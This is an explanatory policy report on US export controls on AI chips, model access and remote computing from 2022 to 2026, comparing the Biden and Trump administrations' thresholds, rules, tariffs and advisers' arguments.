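According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, but its score is the same, since 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring twice as high just for working with shorter numbers. The A100's connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the chip was over the processing limit and right at the connection limit.

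Nvidia kept the A100's computing speed but slowed its connection to other chips to 400 gigabytes per second. It sold the modified chip in China as the A800, and slowed the H100's connection in the same way to make the H800. Slower connections can delay training because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, but engineers can hide much of the delay by having the chips calculate while they communicate.

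The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule dropped the test of connection speed, according to the National Law Review, so a score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to put a chip under the main restriction. It also added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips scoring at least 1,600 fell under the main restriction if their density was 5.92 or more.

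A lower band covered data-centre chips scoring either 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify BIS before sending these chips to China, which gave the government a chance to object.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the controls would have covered a chip with that score.

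| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Score | Connection, gigabytes per second | Density | Restricted from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Outside both rules |

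The H20 was much weaker than the H800 for training, but Nvidia restored the fast connection and gave it faster memory than the H100 had. The 2023 limits didn't account for memory, so the H20 was better at running trained models than its score suggests. Memory speed matters for that work because a chip running a model often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating.

During the debate over the 2023 threshold, the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one of The Wire China's sources. The other three agencies and the White House refused. Buchanan now wishes the administration had used performance density from the start, which would have prevented a year of A800 and H800 sales.

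The 2023 rule also closed two geographical gaps. Chinese companies could no longer avoid the controls by having chips delivered to their foreign subsidiaries, and BIS extended the licence requirement to about 40 more countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China. A senior official told reporters that the updates were "really focused" on closing loopholes, Export Compliance Daily reported.

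### Memory and machines, December 2024

Even without Nvidia, a Chinese company could design an AI processor and fit it with imported high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked in layers and sits beside the processor. South Korean companies made most of this memory. On December 2, 2024, BIS began restricting it when sold separately, if it could move more than a set amount of data per second per square millimetre. The limit did not cover memory already attached to a processor, so Nvidia could still sell its H20 processor to China. Buchanan thinks the administration should have restricted this memory sooner.

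The same package added about 140 names to the Entity List and restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment. BIS had been listing Chinese factories one at a time. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, said this left one listed factory across the street from an unlisted one owned by the same company. The new rule extended American controls to some advanced machines made anywhere in the world, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the best ones and had their own controls. Buchanan said a more aggressive government could have used American law to block nearly all such equipment from the start, without waiting for the allies.

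At that point the best Chinese chips were about five years behind the leading ones, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). In October 2024, reports emerged that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, and BIS responded with a rule requiring chip factories to check their customers more carefully.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025

Officials also worried that China was getting computing power through third countries, particularly in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. A week before Biden left office, BIS published its AI diffusion rule, which required licences for exporting advanced chips to most of the world. The administration wanted to let AI spread abroad, but under conditions it set.

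The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, which could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes made up the bottom tier and could buy essentially none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier.

BIS gave each country in the middle tier an allowance of 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027. An H100 scores 15,824, so the allowance covered about 50,000 H100s. A government could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count against it. Large cloud companies from the top tier could build beyond the allowance if they met security standards, but they had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing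 power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. The American companies among them had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

These percentages were meant to keep computing in the United States and had little to do with smuggling. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted "the lion's share" of American AI computing to stay there, so that the country would not come to depend on the Gulf for computing as it once had for oil. Like his successors in the Trump administration, he wanted other countries to run on American chips, but unlike them he wanted to limit how many those countries could buy.

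The rule was also the first to control model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and chip controls didn't prevent such copying. BIS required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations to countries outside the top tier. Developers needed no licence for models whose weights they published, or for closed models weaker than the best published ones.

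Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*, which left Donald Trump to decide whether to keep it. Just before the deadline, his administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

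### Safety rules and the race

The 10²⁶ threshold came from a safety measure, Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, less than two weeks after BIS banned the A800 and H800. The order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their plans, their protections for the weights, and their safety test results to the government. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

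The order applied a 1950 law on wartime production to AI, which shows how closely the administration tied safety to national security. Officials could use the reports to spot a dangerous model and to see how well a company was protecting its work from Chinese spies. The administration also opened talks with Beijing on AI risks. Sullivan described his approach to China as competing hard while managing the competition to prevent a conflict.

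Biden also used the AI race to justify policies other than denying chips to China. In a National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024, he told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt the newest AI models much faster, on the grounds that the United States otherwise risked losing ground to its rivals. He also made protecting American AI companies from foreign spies an intelligence priority and called for faster data centre construction and easier immigration for AI specialists.

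The same plan included safety measures. The memorandum asked the government's new AI Safety Institute to test at least two leading models before their release, if the companies agreed. An accompanying framework told agencies not to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. The administration reasoned that commanders and analysts would use AI more readily if they trusted it, so testing would help the United States compete. That is plausible for a military, but a company under pressure to release a model may not welcome the delay.

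Buchanan, who worked on the memorandum, compared the danger to the history of the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany worked out how to use to overrun Europe. He told ChinaTalk that a lead in computing power "buys us time", and that the United States would get no credit for the lead if it wasted that time. On this view, the United States could lose the AI race even if the chip controls worked completely.

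### What the critics said

America's three largest makers of chip equipment, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, were the first to object, arguing that the rules held them back while foreign rivals kept selling. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, called the early American move "a down payment" that would show allies the United States was willing to bear some of the cost. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join, but their rules stayed looser than the American ones, so the toolmakers were only partly reassured.

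Nvidia's argument that the controls hurt its sales was weaker than its complaints suggested. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent, according to The Wire China. The company would presumably have sold more without the controls, but its growth elsewhere was fast enough to absorb the loss. One former Commerce official thought Nvidia had lobbied badly. The official said it "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more success arguing over where to draw it.

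Other critics expected the controls to push China into building a stronger chip industry. In December 2024, Raimondo called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand", although her department was writing the rules. But China was trying to become self-sufficient well before 2022, and the administration restricted chipmaking machines partly to keep it from succeeding. Chhabra, who now works at Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that he still expects hardware to be America's advantage "for the next several years". That doesn't fully answer the critics, because the controls gave Chinese companies a new reason to buy chips from one another, and the money could help the industry improve even if it was slow to catch up.

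Labenz pressed Sullivan about the controls' aim, which seemed to keep growing. Defenders of the controls had first talked about weapons, then about stopping China from building leading models, and later about making sure America could run ten times as many AI "workers". Labenz wondered whether the United States was now trying to deny ordinary Chinese people an AI doctor. Sullivan said it wasn't, and that he didn't expect the controls to have that effect. But he conceded that the same chips serve hospitals and armies, and that military-civil fusion left no enforceable way to allow only civilian use. So the administration had to restrict chips broadly, even though its purpose was narrow.

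Labenz also compared the controls to the American oil embargo before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that withholding the most advanced chips was nothing like cutting off a country's oil, and that he had seen no sign of Beijing concluding it must go to war over the controls. He noted that people who made this argument often also said the controls were useless. The two claims are in some tension, but both could be true if the controls hurt China for a few years and then stopped working.

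The Diffusion Rule offended more countries than any earlier chip control. Although the European Union is a single market, only 10 of its 27 members were in the top tier, which left Poland, Portugal and 15 others with limits. In *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*, Mathis quotes the analyst Karl Freund, who warned that for developers in Africa, South America or Asia, Chinese chips might "become your best and perhaps only choice". Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass". The administration could fairly reply that most buyers would never reach the limits and that governments could negotiate higher ones, but this didn't explain why Poland, a NATO ally, needed a limit when Spain did not.

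Buchanan thinks the critics missed their best argument, that BIS had too little money to enforce such complicated rules. He doesn't accept this as a reason not to try, because the government could have hired more people. He helped bring more than a thousand into AI work at other agencies in 2023 and 2024. He says he would have given enforcement more resources if he could do it again.

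## What has Trump's second administration changed in export policy?

Donald Trump's second administration began by tightening the controls it had inherited. In March 2025 BIS added about 80 organisations to the Entity List, more than 50 of them Chinese, including subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. In April the administration extended the controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just under Biden's limits. But by December Trump had agreed to let China buy a chip almost seven times as powerful as the H20. In 2026 his officials also began restricting foreigners' access to American AI models and to rented computing power.

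### The H20 licence and the Huawei guidance

BIS stopped H20 sales without publishing a rule. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and a few days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS can do this with an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for particular products. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes these letters as an informal tool that BIS is using more often, and warns that they make policy easier to reverse at short notice.

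Nvidia told investors about the H20 requirement and said officials were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed, the two features Biden's 2023 thresholds had left out. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips it could no longer sell.

On May 13 BIS announced that it would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau said the rule had hurt relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes this as a move from broad licensing to narrower controls based on risk. But BIS took 18 months to repeal the rule formally, and Morrison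 Foerster points out that in the meantime exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* describes one of them as guidance on using advanced Chinese chips. It was aimed largely at Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS based it on General Prohibition 10, which bars buying, using or servicing goods when you know that somebody broke export law in making or shipping them. A factory almost certainly needs American equipment or software to make a chip as advanced as the Ascend 910C. Under the foreign direct product rule, it therefore needs a licence to make that chip for Huawei, and BIS presumed that nobody had one. Anyone who used the chip could face penalties, even outside the United States.

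The first version of the announcement said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. BIS soon replaced this with a warning about risks but kept the guidance's legal argument. The second document warned companies against letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models for military purposes, and the third listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. Overall, the changes made it easier for most countries to buy from Nvidia and riskier to buy from Huawei, as a strategy of winning market share requires.

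### Fifteen percent of H20 revenue

On July 14, 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license H20 sales to China after all. In August Trump confirmed that, in return for the licenses, Nvidia and its American rival AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling China the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang had bargained him down. He also called the H20 "obsolete". His advisers had a strategic argument for selling the chips, and trade talks with Beijing also played a part, but neither explains why the companies had to pay.

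The 15 percent payment is hard to see as a security measure, since it did nothing to reduce any danger the H20 posed in April. The legal basis was also weak, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export law forbids licence fees. Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation setting out the arrangement. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the autumn quarter, so there was very little revenue to share.

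### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, nine days after Nvidia's announcement. The plan proposed exporting the "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies, and the Export-Import Bank and other agencies would help finance those that met American security requirements. Trump signed an executive order the same day to set up the programme.

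The plan was much stricter about adversaries. It called denying them advanced computing power "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It recommended using location features in the chips to check that they had not gone to a forbidden country, and sending more officials abroad to inspect buyers. It also proposed controlling the parts of chipmaking machines as well as the complete machines. If allies kept selling adversaries what American companies could not, the plan called for Washington to respond with tariffs or the foreign direct product rule.

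Selling to friends is consistent with refusing adversaries, but the plan never recommended selling advanced chips to China. The H20 decision, made before the plan came out, therefore departed from it. In the following months BIS suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies, although that rule closed the kind of loophole the plan criticized. The record on chipmaking equipment is mixed. In August 2025 BIS revoked the standing permission that let the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix send American tools to their factories in China, but it then gave them annual approvals for 2026.

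The administration followed the plan more closely in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 chips from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. If all were B300s, which score about 60,000 each on BIS's measure of processing performance, each company's chips would total 2.1 billion points. Biden's basic allowance for either country would have been 790 million.

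### Which chips qualify under the January 2026 rule

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let approved customers in China buy the H200 in return for a 25 percent payment, but he excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. BIS implemented the decision through the January 2026 rule. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

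| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Score | Memory speed, gigabytes per second | Against the January 2026 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below both |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Below both |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Below both |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both |
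| B300 (Blackwell) | 2,500 | 60,000 | 8,000 | Above both |

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the administration was now willing to let China buy a better chip than the one Biden had banned in 2022. The limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which BIS names along with the H200 as an example of the chips it intended to allow.

BIS scores a chip using whichever number length gives the highest result, and the B300 is especially fast with very short numbers. It does about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 60,000 (15,000 × 4). Developers use such short numbers mostly to run trained models. For training with 16-bit numbers, a B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H200, though its score is nearly four times as high.

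### The conditions on a sale

The rule also limits volume. At the time of an application, exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured by total score. If customers in the United States had received 1 million H200s, China could get up to 500,000. The count starts with the chip's first American shipment, so it includes sales from before anyone planned to export it. Each product also has its own allowance, so the rule only loosely limits China's total computing power. But it discourages Nvidia from designing more chips for China, like the A800 and H20, because a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero.

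An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the buyer or the exporter must test samples from every shipment. The testing takes place in the United States and checks that the chips perform as the application describes. This should stop an exporter from passing off a Blackwell chip as a weaker one, but BIS can't use it to track where the chips go after they reach China.

BIS relies on checks on the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer screens anyone who will use the chips remotely. It must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out the chips may not give the weights of models trained on them to users not listed in the application. Much of this information has to come from the Chinese buyer.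 The checks also depend on separating civilian from military use, a distinction that Jake Sullivan had thought impossible to enforce in China.

The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries. BIS also kept it for Chinese companies' facilities abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China.

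### How the government collects its 25 percent

Sending the chips through the United States also lets the government collect its 25 percent. The January rule does not mention this charge. On January 14, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security. He defined the taxed chips so narrowly that the tariff covers little besides the H200 and MI325X, and he exempted chips for American data centres. Nvidia therefore pays the tariff when it imports an H200 on its way to China, an arrangement that Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) calls a "loophole" in the ban on advanced chips.

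An import tariff does not openly conflict with the bans on export taxes and licence fees, so it is legally safer than the H20 deal. But it is a strange use of Section 232, which is meant for imports that threaten national security, because the tariff applies to these chips only because they are being re-exported. A court might treat it as a tax on exports even though it is collected on import.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a different justification for the sales in a bureau release, saying that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". For months there was little evidence to test this claim. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that American officials were licensing more buyers in July 2026, but deliveries remained negligible.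 Beijing was holding up purchases with its own import licences.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that in August China admitted the first H200s for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The January rule presumed denial for chips going to Chinese data centres abroad, so the US would have had to approve any such chips despite that presumption.

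Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. If customs officers valued them at the sale price, the tariff would have raised about $600 million. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on November 17 that the company had since stopped shipping, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent. Neither Washington nor Beijing had announced a ban.

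### Should foreigners be able to use the best American models?

By spring 2026 the most capable American models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials worried about who could use them. Anthropic had itself limited an early version of its Mythos model to selected organisations in April. Trump at first delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting because he did not want to endanger the lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On June 2 he signed a weaker version, under which companies could let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. It explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

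Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of the same technology, with added safeguards. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer, the government gave the company 90 minutes to comply and had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model. Anthropic could not reliably tell Americans from foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone.

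The government's reasons are still not entirely clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which involved asking Fable to find and fix flaws in a particular piece of software. Anthropic argued that rival models could do the same thing. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

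*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who called Anthropic's response to the government's concerns reckless. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would explain the haste better than a minor flaw in Fable would, but the report of it rests on a single unnamed source.

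On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the order entirely. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security problems and deal with them early, according to the German broadcaster DW. But the Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June to a small group of partners. By mid-July officials were deciding which organisations could use new models, according to two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

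Most of the foreigners who lost access under the June order were in friendly countries, because Anthropic did not offer its models in China even before it. The European Union had won access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited the episode as an example of the danger of relying too much on certain models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the order on the grounds that it kept the models from China.

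A Brookings essay argues that the United States can't export its full AI stack while refusing to give foreigners its best models. This seems right, at least for a ban on all foreigners. A government could still sell allies most of the stack and hold back a dangerous model for a few weeks, but its customers would want to know the conditions in advance. Graylin and Rosenwasser object more broadly that export controls can't stop the most advanced AI from spreading and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home. Even if they are right, a short delay might give defenders time to fix their software, provided they have access to the model. Chatham House complained that the June order had shut out defenders in allied countries.

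### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS told companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power did not count as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. By late 2026, the House had passed a bill to close this gap.

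On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia and another meeting with Xi Jinping, the administration announced its own rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security said was meant to make controls on remote access match those on physical shipments. The rule is intended to make it harder for Chinese and other restricted companies to train advanced models, according to its text as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

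Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. A company's nationality is that of its ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese. An H200 scores 15,824 points, so the threshold is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work across several sites, because BIS adds together the performance of data centres that share work over a network.

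Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that overseas data centres serving restricted companies must also identify the people using their chips. Smaller rentals at unconnected sites remain possible, and BIS still has to find out who is behind each customer.

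The rule finally repealed most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. This left the government without a published control designed for AI models, so a future order like the one in June would probably have to come by letter again. But the rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which Biden had placed in his middle tier. American companies operating in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also restored older requirements for dozens of countries with a higher risk of diversion.

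Under the January rule, a Chinese company may still apply to buy H200s for use in China, with case-by-case review, yet Washington has made it harder to rent the same chips in nearby countries. This combination makes little sense as a way to limit China's computing power, but it makes more sense if Washington mainly wants to know where the chips are or to be paid for them.

### Biden's and Trump's export policies compared

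| | Biden | Trump's second term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Keep the largest possible lead in computing power | Win foreign markets for American technology while keeping the newest chips from China |
| Instrument | Published rules with technical thresholds, later country allowances | Letters to companies, payments and a tariff, as well as published rules |
| Treatment of China | Presumption of denial for most advanced chips | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips; denial for Blackwell; limits on renting abroad |
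| Treatment of other countries | Three tiers, with limits for most countries | No general allowances; large Gulf sales; licences for countries with a risk of diversion; a brief ban on foreign use of two models |
| What stayed the same | Controls on the best chips, on chipmaking machines and on chips made abroad with American technology | All three remain, with exceptions and annual approvals |

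## What did Trump's White House AI advisers argue?

David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios made most of the administration's public case for treating the AI race as a contest for customers. They argued that the United States wins if the rest of the world runs on American chips and models. Sacks and Krishnan added that selling China some of those chips would help. Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 and Krishnan left in June. Trump made several decisions before and after their departures that fit poorly with their argument.

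### Who the advisers were

In December 2024 Trump announced that Sacks would be his czar for AI and cryptocurrency, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal before he became a technology investor, and he co-hosts the *All-In* podcast. In the White House he was a special government employee, a temporary status that lets people keep some of their outside business.

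Krishnan was the senior policy adviser on AI. He had worked at Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook, Twitter and Snap before becoming a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

Kratsios runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy and is the only one of the three who also served in Trump's first administration. He was its chief technology officer and, for a time, the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. Between Trump's terms, he was a managing director at Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts. Transformer reports that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

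Three days after taking office, Trump gave Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser 180 days to write what became the AI Action Plan. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios recalled that his office asked the public for ideas and received about 10,000 responses, some from Hollywood stars. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists the authors as Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Krishnan did not sign the plan, but *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) describes his role in it as central.

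### "Dominance" was the official word

Trump's January 2025 order aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The government's web page for the *AI Action Plan* opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". In their introduction, which Chiang reproduces, the three authors call the plan "our roadmap to victory". On the day of its release, Kratsios said the plan would "cement U.S. dominance", according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*.

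Sacks more often talked about winning. He said Trump's directive in his first week was that "the U.S. has to win the AI race", according to GovCIO Media's *White House AI Czar Outlines Industry's Role in Global AI Race*. But he also used the official word, praising Krishnan's work for "American AI dominance" when Krishnan resigned. None of these statements contains the phrase "American AI supremacy", which is probably how other people describe the policy and not an official slogan.

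Much of this language would also have suited Biden's officials. Trump wrote in the plan that technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Kratsios (2025) reminded Asian and Pacific ministers, in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, that Trump had compared the AI race to the space race in his speech on the plan. The advisers differed from Biden's team mainly in how they proposed to judge whether the United States was winning.

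### The argument in four premises

Sacks defined winning as a state of affairs in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Krishnan was briefer. "The metric is market share," he told an interviewer in September 2025, in a conversation that Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) describes. As a case for selling chips to China, their argument has four premises:

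1. AGI is not imminent, so a short lead in the laboratory won't decide the race.
2. The winner is the country whose chips, models and applications the world uses.
3. If American companies can't sell in China, Huawei has that market to itself and spends the revenue on catching up.
4. Selling China good chips, but not the best ones, keeps it dependent on the United States without giving away the lead.

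The claim about market share, taken alone, supports exporting as much as possible to friendly countries while still refusing to sell to China, which is close to what the Action Plan recommended. The case for selling to China also depends on the other three claims.

### Is AGI far off?

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found a smaller advance than they had expected. Krishnan concluded that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he was right, the United States had little to gain from delaying Chinese laboratories by a few months. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites authors who argue that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals will struggle to copy it quickly, so the United States should tighten chip controls "to the limits of enforceability".

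One product launch was weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The blog post *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes a reply to Krishnan pointing out that OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model. The company could have used the name for a reasoning model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post also objects that people who say "imminent" AGI has been disproved often mean only that it won't arrive very soon, yet they make policy as if it were decades away. That is a serious problem for an argument about chips, because a Chinese company that buys an H200 in 2026 may still be using it in 2030.

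Progress in 2026 made Krishnan's claim much harder to defend and strengthened the case that AGI might be a few years away. The newest models' hacking abilities alarmed officials, and in May Krishnan himself helped broker an agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI that gave the government 30 days to examine their new models before release. By September, leaders of AI companies were publicly warning that the technology was developing so fast that it might go rogue.

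The administration's replies did not really answer the objection. Krishnan had compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, a technology still in its "early era". Trump called fears that a superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. But AI could give the first country that has it a large advantage even if it doesn't threaten humanity.

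Sacks's own warnings are also hard to reconcile with the claim that a short lead matters little. While he was czar, he thought Chinese models were "maybe three to six months" behind, according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*. In June 2026 he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If a lead of that size is worth protecting from overregulation, it is presumably also worth protecting from chip sales. Sacks could answer that regulation would slow America a lot while chip sales would speed China up only a little. That may be true, but it would be a reason to compare the two effects, not to think the lead unimportant.

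### Does the biggest market decide the winner?

Kratsios traced the idea of exporting a whole American stack to his first term in government, when he travelled the world asking ministers to "rip and replace" Huawei's telecommunications equipment. He thought Western equipment was better, but many ministers didn't want it because the United States could not offer it in an attractive package. He expected the problem to be worse with AI, because governments would feed tax and health records into the models that ran their public services, and he did not want those models to come from an adversary.

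This time, Kratsios said, the United States had the better product and only had to make it easy to buy. A large American company employs people to compare clouds, models and applications and make the sellers compete, but a technology minister in a small country often wants AI without knowing exactly what to ask for. Kratsios wanted to offer such ministers complete packages, with loans from public finance agencies more used to paying for aircraft and ports. In February 2026 he told governments at a summit in India that they could have "real AI sovereignty" by owning systems built with American components, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

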